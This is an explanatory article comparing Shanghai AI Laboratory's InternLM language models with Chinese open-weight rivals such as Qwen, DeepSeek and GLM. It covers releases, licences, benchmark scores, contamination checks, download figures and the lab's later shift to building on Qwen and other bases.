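# InternLM among China's open-weight language models, 2023 to 2025

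## What are InternLM and the five model families it is compared with?

InternLM is a series of large language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China. The lab announced the first model in June 2023 and began putting smaller versions online for anyone to download about a month later. Five other Chinese developers also released downloadable models around that time: Alibaba with Qwen, Zhipu AI with ChatGLM, 01.AI with Yi, and Baichuan and DeepSeek with models named after the companies. At the end of 2023, it was unclear which of the six would last.

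A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Developers count parameters in billions, so a 7B model has about seven billion. They measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window, also measured in tokens, is how much text the model can process at once. Training on general text produces a base model, which continues a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Further training on instructions and conversations turns it into a chat model, the kind most people use.

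Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes openness as a gradient. Many people hold that a model is only truly "open source" if its makers also share the training data and code, which few developers do. Models also differ in their licences. The standard Apache 2.0 and MIT software licences allow almost any use, including commercial use, while some developers wrote their own licences with more conditions.

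Parameter counts from 2023 and 2025 aren't directly comparable, because most early models use all their parameters for every token. Many later ones are "mixtures of experts", which split the network into parts and use only a few for each token, so a model with hundreds of billions of parameters may need only as much computation per token as a much smaller one.

| Developer and family | Kind of owner | First open release | Main open releases to the end of 2025 | Largest open model by then, and licence |
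|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory: InternLM | State-backed institute | InternLM-7B, July 2023 | InternLM-20B (Sept 2023), InternLM2 (Jan 2024), InternLM2.5 (July 2024), InternLM3-8B (Jan 2025) | 20B; free for research, commercial use on application. InternLM3-8B: Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba: Qwen | Large company | Qwen-7B, Aug 2023 | Qwen1.5 (Feb 2024), Qwen2 (June 2024), Qwen2.5 (Sept 2024), Qwen3 (Apr 2025) | Qwen3-Coder, 480B; Apache 2.0 |
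| DeepSeek | Hedge-fund offshoot | DeepSeek Coder, Nov 2023 | V2 (May 2024), V3 (Dec 2024), R1 (Jan 2025), V3.2 (Dec 2025) | V3 and R1, 671B; MIT for R1 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai): ChatGLM, later GLM | University spin-off | ChatGLM-6B, Mar 2023 | ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 (2023), GLM-4-9B (June 2024), GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-4.7 (Dec 2025) | GLM-4.5 and successors, about 355B; MIT |
| Baichuan | Venture-funded start-up | Baichuan-7B, June 2023 | Baichuan 2 (Sept 2023), Baichuan-M1 (Jan 2025), Baichuan-M2 (Aug 2025) | Baichuan-M2, 32B; Apache 2.0 |
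| 01.AI: Yi | Venture-funded start-up | Yi-6B and Yi-34B, Nov 2023 | Yi-1.5 (May 2024), Yi-Coder (Sept 2024) | Yi-1.5-34B; Apache 2.0 |

Alibaba invested in two of the other owners in the table, Zhipu and 01.AI, while building Qwen itself. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University in 2019, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former Microsoft executive turned investor, founded 01.AI in March 2023.

Licences became more permissive over the period. Alibaba had put restrictive terms on the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek had attached conditions to V3. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that both companies switched to standard permissive licences in 2025, for Qwen3 and R1. InternLM's licence also became more permissive. According to the InternLM model card, the weights of the first 7B model were open to academic researchers, and companies could get a free commercial licence by filling in a form. The lab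 kept the form for InternLM2.5, then dropped it and adopted Apache 2.0 for InternLM3 in January 2025.

### The InternLM line

The first InternLM had 104 billion parameters, and nobody outside the project could download it. *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM* (Liu, 2024) dates its release to 7 June 2023, when the model was announced and described in a technical paper. Shanghai AI Lab made it with SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that started in image recognition, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

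The InternLM Team's *InternLM* describes training on 1.6 trillion tokens, three quarters of them web text, with code the next largest share at 7.6%. The developers divided the training into phases, each with its own data mix and target ability, and used what they learned in one phase to adjust the mix for the next. This let them correct course without restarting a run that takes months. On 1,024 graphics processors, their system handled about 204 tokens per processor per second, a rate at which the whole corpus would take roughly 89 days. They then turned the base model into a chat model by training it on about five million example prompts and responses, and then on preferences between answers.

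The weights stayed private. The Decoder, in *With "InternLM", China enters the race for large language models*, noted that only the documentation was available, along with a promise on GitHub, the code-sharing site, to share more later. Outsiders therefore had to take most of the test results on trust. (The exception was C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, where the scores came from the benchmark's own server.)

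The lab showed an upgraded 104B model on 6 July 2023, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinmin Weekly (2023), a Shanghai magazine, the developers had increased the training text to 1.8 trillion tokens and the context window from about 2,000 tokens to 8,000. The first open model, InternLM-7B, seems to have come out around the same time. The lab's published test results for it are dated 6 July, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists InternLM's GitHub repository as created that day. Neither is a release notice, but together they are good evidence for an early July release. The lab released base and chat versions, both with 8,000-token context windows.

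For a while the InternLM name covered large private models as well as small open ones. SenseTime reported in its 2023 interim results that the 7B model's weights, training code and parts of its training data were open. It also mentioned an InternLM-70B and a 123B version that would power its chatbot, SenseChat, from September. Neither of these larger models appears in InternLM's list of open releases on GitHub. The public release that September was a 20B model. According to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *InternLM* model card, it was trained on over 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and the main design choice was to give it 60 layers, where 7B and 13B models usually had 32 or 40, on the theory that depth helps when parameters are limited.

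InternLM2 followed on 17 January 2024 in 7B and 20B sizes, with a 1.8B size two weeks later. It was the most generous release in the series. For the two larger sizes, the lab published the model at four points in its training: two base versions, a chat version that had learned only from example conversations, and a final chat version that had also learned from human preferences. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) explain in *InternLM2 Technical Report* that they wanted other researchers to be able to study what each stage changes, which is hard to do with only a finished chat model.

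InternLM2 also follows the structural design of LLaMA, the open model family from the American company Meta, so that software written for LLaMA would work with it with few changes. The lab still trained its own weights, starting with passages of 4,000 tokens and moving on to 32,000 so that the model could handle long documents.

The lab released the 7B versions of InternLM2.5 on 3 July 2024, including a chat model with a context window extended to a million tokens, and added 1.8B and 20B versions in early August. A million tokens is the length of several long novels. Using the full window required four A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which most hobbyists did not have.

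The line then narrowed to a single chat model, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, released on 15 January 2025 with no base version or other sizes. It could answer directly or first work through a long chain of reasoning. The lab's main selling point was low training cost. According to InternLM's documentation, the model was trained on 4 trillion tokens and cost over 75% less to train than other models of similar size. That percentage is probably an accounting figure.

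Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. Four trillion is a little over a fifth of that, so the claimed saving matches the difference in training text, but this match is not evidence of what either developer spent.

### InternLM, InternVL and Intern-S1

The lab released its next flagship six months later under a different name, and commentators often treat the two as one. *Intern Large Models*, Shanghai AI Laboratory's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists three main lines separately: InternLM, the language series; InternVL, which handles images together with text; and Intern-S1, a model for scientific work.

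The prefix "Intern" is older than all three. It was originally the name of a vision model from SenseTime, the lab and several universities, and the InternLM Team turned it into a brand for the whole range. The names are easy to confuse because Intern-S1 is published under a Hugging Face account called "internlm", and the lab also has a vision model called InternLM-XComposer. The dates get mixed up too. The European Open Source AI Index's *Intern-S1* entry links to a 2026 model but gives the release date as March 2024, the month of the InternLM2 paper.

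The lab launched Intern-S1 and released its weights at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, as TMTPost reported in *Shanghai AI Lab Releases and Open-Sources the First Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025). The model has 241 billion parameters and uses 28 billion of them for each token. According to *Intern-S1* (Intern-S1 Team, 2025), its language part started as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the part that reads images is a 6-billion-parameter network from the lab's own vision work. The largest "Intern" model of 2025 therefore contains no InternLM model.

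The lab's own contribution was mostly scientific. It trained the model on another 5 trillion tokens, more than half from scientific fields, and added a component for measurements over time, such as seismic waves and brain recordings. It also changed how the model splits text into tokens. The letter C has different meanings in a DNA sequence, a chemical formula and a multiple-choice question, but an ordinary model starts from the same internal representation for all three. Intern-S1 detects molecules and proteins in the input and handles them separately. For chemical formulas, each token holds up to 70% more characters than in Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1.

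A successor, Intern-S1-Pro, followed on 4 February 2026 with a trillion parameters, of which about 22 billion are used for any one problem, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). Any mention of a trillion-parameter "InternLM" refers to this model. The largest InternLM ever available for public download had 20 billion parameters.

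### What became of the rivals

Alibaba and DeepSeek were still training and opening new models at the end of 2025. Of the other three companies, two changed course.

01.AI reached a valuation of over a billion dollars within eight months of its founding. In January 2025 Lee denied rumours that he was negotiating to sell the team that trained its base models to Alibaba's cloud division. Two months later the company stopped training large language models from scratch and began selling tailored business systems that run on DeepSeek's models. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues still listed it among the fast-growing start-ups pursuing open models, but that description was out of date by then.

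Baichuan released its last major open general-purpose text series, Baichuan 2, in September 2023. Its main open language models of 2025, Baichuan-M1 and Baichuan-M2, are both medical models.

Zhipu began using the name Z.ai abroad in July 2025, the same month it released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence. On 8 January 2026 it listed its shares in Hong Kong, becoming the first of China's major language-model companies to go public. In late February, growth left the company short of computing power. It restricted new sign-ups, and its shares fell 23%. By August 2026 the stock market valued it at about 62 billion US dollars, and it was still releasing new GLM models.

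## How did InternLM score against its Chinese rivals?

In early 2024 InternLM2 did about as well on exam questions as the best Chinese models of its size, and clearly better on school arithmetic. The lab produced those results itself, and the arithmetic lead came from a short final phase of training. A year later InternLM3 could still match a Qwen model of similar size, but by then Alibaba and DeepSeek had open models many times larger, and InternLM had none of that size.

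### InternLM2 against models of its own size

The fullest comparison is in the technical report on InternLM2, which the lab published in March 2024. Developers have long since replaced every model in it, so it is useful now only as history. Cai and colleagues used about 30 tests. Five of them give most of the picture:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and sciences.
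- C-Eval is a Chinese equivalent, with 52 subjects at four levels of difficulty.
- GSM8K has about 1,300 word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH has much harder problems, from high-school competitions.
- HumanEval has 164 small programming tasks in Python.

Scores are percentages of correct answers. The testers put four or five solved examples in front of each question.

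| Base model | MMLU | C-Eval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 65.8 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 20.2 | 56.1 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 62.7 | 67.2 | 60.7 | 19.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 59.7 | 63.1 | 54.0 | 13.4 | 36.0 (chat model) |
| Baichuan2-7B | 54.7 | 56.2 | 24.6 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
| InternLM2-20B | 67.7 | 68.5 | 76.1 | 25.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 67.9 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 25.1 | 30.5 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 59.6 | 59.2 | 52.6 | 10.1 | 23.2 |

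Among the small models, InternLM2-7B led on everything except C-Eval, where the slightly smaller ChatGLM3 was ahead. Among the larger models, Qwen-14B matched InternLM2-20B on MMLU and beat it by three points on C-Eval, despite having 30% fewer parameters. InternLM2-20B was 16 points ahead on GSM8K, but the two were almost tied on MATH. On MathBench, a bilingual set of theory and application problems, Qwen-14B led by 46.2 to 38.7 in Chinese and 39.7 to 36.9 in English. The MATH and MathBench results suggest that InternLM2 was not much better at mathematics in general.

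The chat models' results were similarly split. On AlignBench, a Chinese test in which another AI model marks open-ended answers out of ten, InternLM2's 20B chat model scored 6.8 and Qwen's 14B scored 5.4. The InternLM model had scored 5.3 before the lab trained it on human preferences. After that training, its score fell from 48.7 to 42.2 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about things like capital letters and required keywords. Qwen-14B scored 43.8 on the same test.

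### Where the arithmetic lead came from

For the last phase of InternLM2's pretraining, the lab selected 24 billion tokens of text, roughly 1% of all the text the model trained on. About two thirds of the selected text was on science, technology and mathematics. The lab released two base versions of the model, one from before this phase and one from after it.

InternLM2-7B's score rose from 36.0 to 70.8 on GSM8K and from 31.1 to 56.1 on HumanEval, a set of beginner programming tasks. But it gained only two points on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and fell from 54.1 to 51.8 on MBPP, another set of beginner programming tasks.

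Before the final phase, then, InternLM2-7B was far behind both Qwen-7B and ChatGLM3 on arithmetic. Afterwards it was ten points ahead of ChatGLM3. The phase moved the score by more than three times that gap, so the ranking of these models on GSM8K may depend more on what each developer added late in training than on general ability. (The rivals weren't innocent of this. According to Cai and colleagues, earlier Qwen and GLM models also had instruction-style or high-quality data mixed into their basic training.)

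To keep test questions out of the selected text, Cai and colleagues filtered out material related to the tests. They then checked GSM8K for contamination by measuring each model's "loss" on three sets of questions with their answers. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model trained on that text or something close to it. The first set was GSM8K's test questions, and the second was its training questions, which the benchmark's makers published for developers to use. GPT-4 wrote the third set in the same style, as a reference that no model could have trained on.

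| Base model | Test loss minus training-question loss | Test loss minus reference loss |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B, before the final phase | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.65 | −0.12 |
| Baichuan2-7B | −0.01 | 0.02 |

A model that trained on neither the test questions nor the training questions should predict both about equally well, so its value in the middle column should be near zero. InternLM2-7B's value was near zero before the final phase and rose to 0.34 after it. The text selected for that phase almost certainly included GSM8K's training questions or close variants of them. This is within the rules, but it means that InternLM2 had trained on this kind of problem, while Baichuan2-7B, which scored 24.6, probably had not.

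The right-hand column is a check for whether test questions leaked into training, accidentally or deliberately. A clearly negative figure would suggest that they had. InternLM2-7B's 0.02 gives no sign of a leak. Qwen-14B has the most suspicious figure, but even that isn't proof, since GPT-4's imitations of the questions may be slightly harder or easier to predict than the originals.

Practice also can't explain the whole ranking, because Qwen-7B shows a bigger gap on the training questions than InternLM2-7B does but scored 17 points lower on the test.

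### Missing rivals and copied rows

In their introduction, Cai and colleagues list LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek as notable open models and write that InternLM2 outperforms them. Their result tables include no DeepSeek model, so the claim is unsupported for DeepSeek.

They also left out Yi, which is arguably worse. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group behind a popular public ranking of chatbots, had listed Yi-34B-Chat as one of the two best open models the previous December. Comparing a 34B model with a 20B one would have been unfair, but 01.AI had released a 6B version at the same time. The newer Qwen1.5 appears only in the two tests of tool use, where its 14B chat model scored slightly higher than InternLM2's 20B on one and slightly lower on the other.

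Some of the exam scores must be copying errors, because the early versions of InternLM2-20B and InternLM2-7B have identical scores on all five exam tests but different scores on every other test. It's impossible to tell which model's exam scores are wrong. This undermines the claim that the final phase of training significantly improved exam scores at both sizes.

The errors in the scores for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 are worse. Its five exam scores are repeated exactly as its scores on five unrelated language tests, giving it 51.1 for translation when no other chat model scored above 17.3. Its reasoning scores are identical to Baichuan2-7B's. Cai and colleagues report that InternLM2's 20B chat model beat GPT-3.5 by 26.4 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but that margin depends on one of these suspect scores. These errors don't affect the Chinese rivals' scores in the first table above, but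 they suggest that nobody checked the tables very closely.

### OpenCompass as product and judge

Nearly all of these scores come from OpenCompass, a testing toolkit that InternLM's own lab develops. Scores depend on details such as the wording of the prompt, the number of solved examples it includes, and how the software extracts the answer from the model's reply. A developer could therefore choose settings that suit its own model without falsifying anything.

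The usual reply is that OpenCompass is open, so anyone can inspect the settings and rerun the tests, and that rivals, including the Qwen developers, have used it too. This is reasonable, though it doesn't show that anyone has independently checked the results.

A better check is whether the lab's figures for a rival match the rival's own. When the lab released InternLM3, it published OpenCompass scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) had already reported Alibaba's own measurements of the same two chat models. Three tests appear in both sets of results under the same name and with no obvious difference in version, including MMLU-Pro, a harder form of MMLU.

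| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, lab's figure | Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's figure | Llama 3.1 8B, lab's figure | Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 56.2 | 56.3 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| HumanEval | 85.4 | 84.8 | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 |

The figures differ by at most 0.7 points, and the lab's are slightly more favorable to Qwen on two of the three. This is fairly strong evidence that the lab did not understate its rival's scores, at least in January 2025.

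Different developers' scores for the same model don't always agree this closely. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the lab gave Google's Gemma 2 27B a score of 29.3, while Alibaba gave it 38.4. The lab's own InternLM2.5-20B scored 33.3, which is above the lab's figure for Gemma but below Alibaba's, though InternLM might also have scored higher under Alibaba's settings. Small leads are therefore very weak evidence that one model is better when the scores come from different developers.

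### InternLM2.5 and InternLM3 against Qwen

How InternLM2.5 appeared to rank depended more on the lab's choice of opponents than on its choice of software. The model card for the 20B chat version compares it only with Gemma 2 27B, not with any Chinese rival. InternLM was ahead on four of the five tests, including MATH (64.7 to 50.1) and CMMLU, a test of Chinese subjects (79.7 to 63.3), and slightly behind on MMLU.

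Alibaba also tested Gemma, so it can serve as a rough yardstick. InternLM2.5-20B beat Gemma on MATH by about 15 points in the lab's tests. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model released the following month, beat Gemma by about 26 points in Alibaba's tests. The settings weren't identical, but a gap of about 11 points probably reflects a real lead for Qwen.

The smallest models followed the same pattern. According to InternLM's documentation, the 1.8B base model of InternLM2.5 beat Qwen2-1.5B on reasoning, mathematics and code but trailed it on CMMLU, GPQA and MMLU, where it scored 53.5 to Qwen's 57.5. Within weeks, Alibaba replaced its model with Qwen2.5-1.5B, for which it reported 60.9 on MMLU and 35.0 on MATH, compared with 27.3 on MATH for InternLM2.5-1.8B.

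InternLM3, the 8B chat model of January 2025, was the strongest showing against Qwen. InternLM published 16 scores for it next to those of Qwen2.5-7B, and InternLM3 was ahead on 14. A selection:

| Test | InternLM3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| CMMLU (Chinese subjects) | 83.1 | 75.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.6 | 56.2 |
| HumanEval | 82.3 | 85.4 |
| IFEval | 79.3 | 71.7 |
| MATH-500 | 83.0 (thinking mode) | 72.4 |
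| AIME 2024 | 20.0 (thinking mode) | 16.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (AI judge) | 51.1 | 30.3 |

The mathematics comparison is unfair because InternLM3 used its reasoning mode while Qwen2.5-7B answered normally. AIME, a competition for American high-school students, had 30 problems that year, so the difference between 20.0 and 16.7 is one problem. Qwen's lead on HumanEval is five tasks out of 164.

Even so, InternLM3 at least matched Qwen2.5 on general knowledge, and was well ahead on Chinese subjects, on following instructions and in the AI judge's ratings. It was also trained on far less text. Token counts leave out the cost of preparing the text, which may have been large for both developers. But the result suggests that the lab's researchers were good at choosing data, and that something else held InternLM back.

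Size is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference in scores. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes, built with much the same data and methods, so its results show roughly how much extra parameters raise scores. On MMLU, the base models scored 74.2 at 7B, 79.7 at 14B, 83.3 at 32B and 86.1 at 72B. On MATH, scores rose from 49.8 at 7B to 62.1 at 72B. InternLM's models went up to only 20B, while Yi had a 34B model, Qwen a 72B and DeepSeek a 671B.

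Size doesn't explain everything, because Qwen was also improving quickly at each size. The Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 85.4 on GSM8K in Alibaba's tests. InternLM2-20B, released eight months earlier and almost three times as large, had scored 76.1 in its own lab's tests. Alibaba's developers seem not to have regarded InternLM as a close competitor by then. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* compares Qwen2.5 with Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Yi-1.5-34B on standard tests, but not with InternLM.

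### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a ranking that LMSYS started, does not rely on developers to evaluate their own models. Users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Only one InternLM model, the 20B chat version of InternLM2.5, appeared in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in mid-October 2025, when the list ran to rank 255 with many ties.

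| Chat model | Rank |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 123 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 178 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 185 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 185 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 187 |
| Yi-34B | 191 |
| Qwen-14B | 213 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 244 |

InternLM2.5-20B did better than some much larger models from 2023, including Yi-34B, which had been among the best open models less than two years before. But it only tied with Qwen1.5-14B, which was smaller and six months older. Google's Gemma 2 27B, which InternLM beat on four of five tests in the lab's comparison, ranked 133rd, while InternLM shared rank 185 with the 2B version of Gemma 2. Even if voters seldom ask about the Chinese subjects on which InternLM was strongest, that hardly explains a difference of 52 places. InternLM2.5 seems to have been better at exams than at the things people ask chatbots to do.

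Ratings show how large the gaps are, which ranks don't. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the Arena's data from June of that year, gives InternLM's model a rating of 1166 from 10,599 votes and the row that matches Qwen2.5-72B a rating of 1275. On this kind of scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes, so Qwen's 109-point lead means it should win about 65% of the votes against InternLM's model. The InternLM model's rank fell from 125 to 139 when the site adjusted for style, such as how wordy the answers are, which suggests that some of its votes were for presentation.

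Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game rankings like the Arena's, and that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their makers' reports. They still use an Arena ranking for their table of the 25 top-scoring open models on 4 December 2025. Of the six families compared here, Qwen has nine models in the table, DeepSeek has seven and GLM has three, while InternLM, Baichuan and Yi have none. GLM-4.6 ranked first overall, with a rating of 1442.

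Every model in that table whose name gives its size has at least 30 billion parameters, so the largest InternLM would have been smaller than any of them. The lab also had no newer InternLM to enter, and even its small scientific model of 2025 was built on Qwen3, according to the model card *Intern S1 mini*. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese, and they trail the strongest closed ones by some months.

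## How widely was InternLM used, and why did its makers turn to Qwen?

In mid-2026, Alibaba's 35B Qwen model had roughly 900 times the monthly downloads of the lab's 35B model, which was a retrained Qwen. By then the lab had been building its main models on other developers' work for about a year. It has explained what it wanted to add to Qwen more fully than why it chose Qwen, so its reasons must partly be inferred.

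### What a download count shows

Hugging Face displays each model's downloads over the past month. The count measures file requests, many of which are automated. A server that fetches a model again whenever it restarts can add hundreds of downloads without adding a user. A company that downloads a model once is counted once, even if it uses the model to serve a million customers.

Hugging Face's count also leaves out many copies downloaded elsewhere. GitCode, a Chinese site, hosts a copy of *Intern-S2-Preview*, the lab's 35B model. Zhao (2026), in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, reported that developers could download two of the lab's models from a national supercomputing platform. Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source has complete data. But Qwen also directs users to ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing site, as well as to Hugging Face, so missing downloads can't easily explain a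 very large gap between two Chinese developers.

Monthly download counts favour new releases, while all-time totals favour older models. Developers' own totals can be higher than either. In August 2026 Alibaba reported 3 billion Qwen downloads, but Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion for the year so far, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 derivative models, about twice the 151,448 on Hugging Face, though it may have included other sites. The Hugging Face count was still 2.6 times Meta's.

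### Who gained from the rise of Chinese models

Chinese developers had 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. The other two thirds belonged to neither group. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Qwen passed Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63% of new derivative models that month were built on Chinese ones.

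Derivatives are probably better evidence of use than downloads, since somebody has to make each one, although some are only compressed copies. In *Latest open artifacts (#11)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) counted the models they chose as notable for Interconnects, a newsletter on open AI. Western organisations had released about 60% of them, but most of these Western models relied on Chinese ones, chiefly Qwen.

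Alibaba and DeepSeek accounted for most of this growth. By early 2025, Alibaba's models had more derivatives on Hugging Face than those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined, according to US government figures that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce.

### The lab's share

These monthly download counts come from the lab's and Qwen's pages on Hugging Face. A "compressed" version stores its parameters less precisely to save memory.

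| Model | Parameters | Date of count | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35B | July 2026 | 6,450,000 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 35B | June 2026 | 6,982 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 480B | March 2026 | 57,900 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 31B | Late 2025 | 56,700 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 241B | Late 2025 | 10,400 |
| Intern-S1, compressed | 241B | Late 2025 | 4,220 |
| Intern-S1, compressed | 241B | July 2026 | 1,295 |
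| Intern-S1-Pro | 1,000B | September 2026 | 3,260 |
| Atria Dawn Preview | 744B | September 2026 | 806 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-397B | 397B | August 2026 | 404 |

Qwen3-Coder is twice as large as Intern-S1 but had far more downloads, according to Qwen's page, so size isn't the main reason Intern-S1 had fewer. Size does reduce downloads, because few people can run large models. The full version of Intern-S1 needs eight A100 processors, and even the compressed one needs four H100s, according to its model card.

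The best comparison is between the two 35B models, whose download counts were taken about a month apart. Qwen's had 6.45 million downloads, and its compressed version had another 7.65 million. The lab designed its own model for scientific work, so it would be expected to have fewer users, but specialisation alone is unlikely to explain a 900-fold difference.

The table shows that the successors to InternLM2 and InternLM2.5 get little use on Hugging Face. None of these figures covers those two models in 2024, when they were new, so the table can't show how popular InternLM was at its peak.

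The lab's vision models had many more downloads than its scientific ones. On Shanghai AI Laboratory's page in late 2025, the 241B InternVL had more than twice as many downloads as the compressed Intern-S1, which has the same number of parameters. The smaller InternVL3.5-30B had over five times as many as the 241B InternVL.

There is less evidence for the other Chinese families. Meinhardt and colleagues' chart of cumulative downloads covers only Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, so it doesn't rank GLM, Baichuan, Yi or InternLM. Follower counts give some idea of attention. In March 2025, DeepSeek had 46,700 followers on Hugging Face and Baichuan had 350. Baichuan 2 had 4,119 stars on GitHub, but its code last changed in November 2024, according to ecosyste.ms. People rarely remove their stars, so the count reflects past interest.

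The lab had about 130 models on Hugging Face in September 2026, compared with 87 for DeepSeek that May, but publishing more models did not bring it more users.

Download counts also leave out the lab's software. XTuner trains models, and LMDeploy compresses them and runs them on servers. Both work with other developers' models, so a company that uses LMDeploy to run Qwen adds nothing to InternLM's count. The clearest evidence of their value comes from the lab itself. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that the lab used these tools to train a model four times the size of Intern-S1 with only about a 20% loss in training efficiency. Outside developers have alternatives, and the lab's own instructions for Intern-S2-Preview also cover vLLM and SGLang, two competing programs for running models.

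### The Interconnects ranking

Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*, from August 2025, sorted 19 Chinese developers by the quality and quantity of their contributions to open AI, and explicitly not by raw ability. DeepSeek and Qwen were in the top group, "at the frontier". Zhipu and Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, were in the second.

InternLM was in the third group, where it shared an entry with OpenGVLab, the lab's vision team. The third group was for developers that had recently turned to open releases, had weaker models or had a somewhat different focus. Baichuan and 01.AI were unranked and appeared only in a list of well-known start-ups.

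The joint entry probably helped InternLM, because Interconnects described the two groups as best known for InternVL, and recent versions of InternVL already used Qwen as their language model.

### How the base models changed

A model that handles images usually has a vision part, which turns a picture into numbers, and a language part, which processes those numbers along with the text. The lab could therefore replace InternLM with Qwen and keep its own vision work.

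| Model | Released | Language model it started from |
|---|---|---|
| Early InternVL | Before 2025 | Mostly InternLM |
| InternVL3 | 2025 | Qwen2.5 |
| Intern-S1 | July 2025 | Qwen3-235B |
| Intern-S1-mini | 2025 | Qwen3-8B |
| Intern-S1-Pro | February 2026 | Intern-S1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | By June 2026 | Qwen3.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-397B | By August 2026 | Probably Qwen3.5-397B |
| Atria Dawn Preview | September 2026 | GLM-5.2 |
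| Sage-Interaction | November 2026 | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |

Intern-S1 was the biggest step because the lab trained it on a further 5 trillion tokens, far more than a typical derivative gets and more than the lab had used for all of InternLM3.

The lab built Intern-S1-Pro by enlarging Intern-S1, so its language part still descends from Qwen3. Intern-S1 is a mixture of experts, in which a small "router" selects the experts used for each token. The developers made a larger set of experts from the existing ones, divided it into groups and had the router select from every group. They gave each group copies of experts that the old router had tended to rank first or second.

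In a trial on a 30B model, this method slightly outperformed the original after 2,000 training steps. Spreading experts of different ranks across the groups lowered the score by more than 20 points. The developers then trained the enlarged model on another 6 trillion tokens of text and images. Two models wrote the image captions, and the lab had trained one of them from a Qwen vision model.

In 2026 the lab again used an Alibaba model, this time a newer one, as the base for its 35B Intern-S2-Preview. The model card describes Intern-S2-Preview as "continued pretrained from Qwen3.5". The lab reports that it matches Intern-S1-Pro on several core scientific tasks with less than 4% of the parameters. Better scientific training accounts for some of that, but the newer Qwen probably helped too.

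The model card for the larger version, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B*, does not name a base model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which NVIDIA compressed to make *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B NVFP4 V2*, is the same size. Since the 35B version came from Qwen3.5, the 397B version very likely did too.

The lab's latest models show that it isn't tied to Alibaba. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that Zhipu made GLM-5.2 open source in June 2026. About three months later the lab released Atria Dawn Preview, a model for research and engineering tasks built on GLM-5.2. Zhao attributes the model to the lab, though the contact addresses in Guo, Gui and colleagues' *Atria Dawn* (2026) are at Fudan University. In November the InternLM team released Sage-Interaction, a 9B model for live spoken conversation. According to Yang (2026), in *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction*,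 it builds on MiniCPM-o 4.5, from a family of small models with roots at Tsinghua University.

### Why the lab chose Qwen

The lab said it aimed to make open models better at science. The *Intern-S1* technical report shows that open models' scores had risen quickly on popular tests of general ability, but not on tests of chemistry and materials science. The developers attributed this to a shortage of scientific text, which makes up only about 2% of ordinary web data in the fields they wanted. Their filtering raised that share to over 50%.

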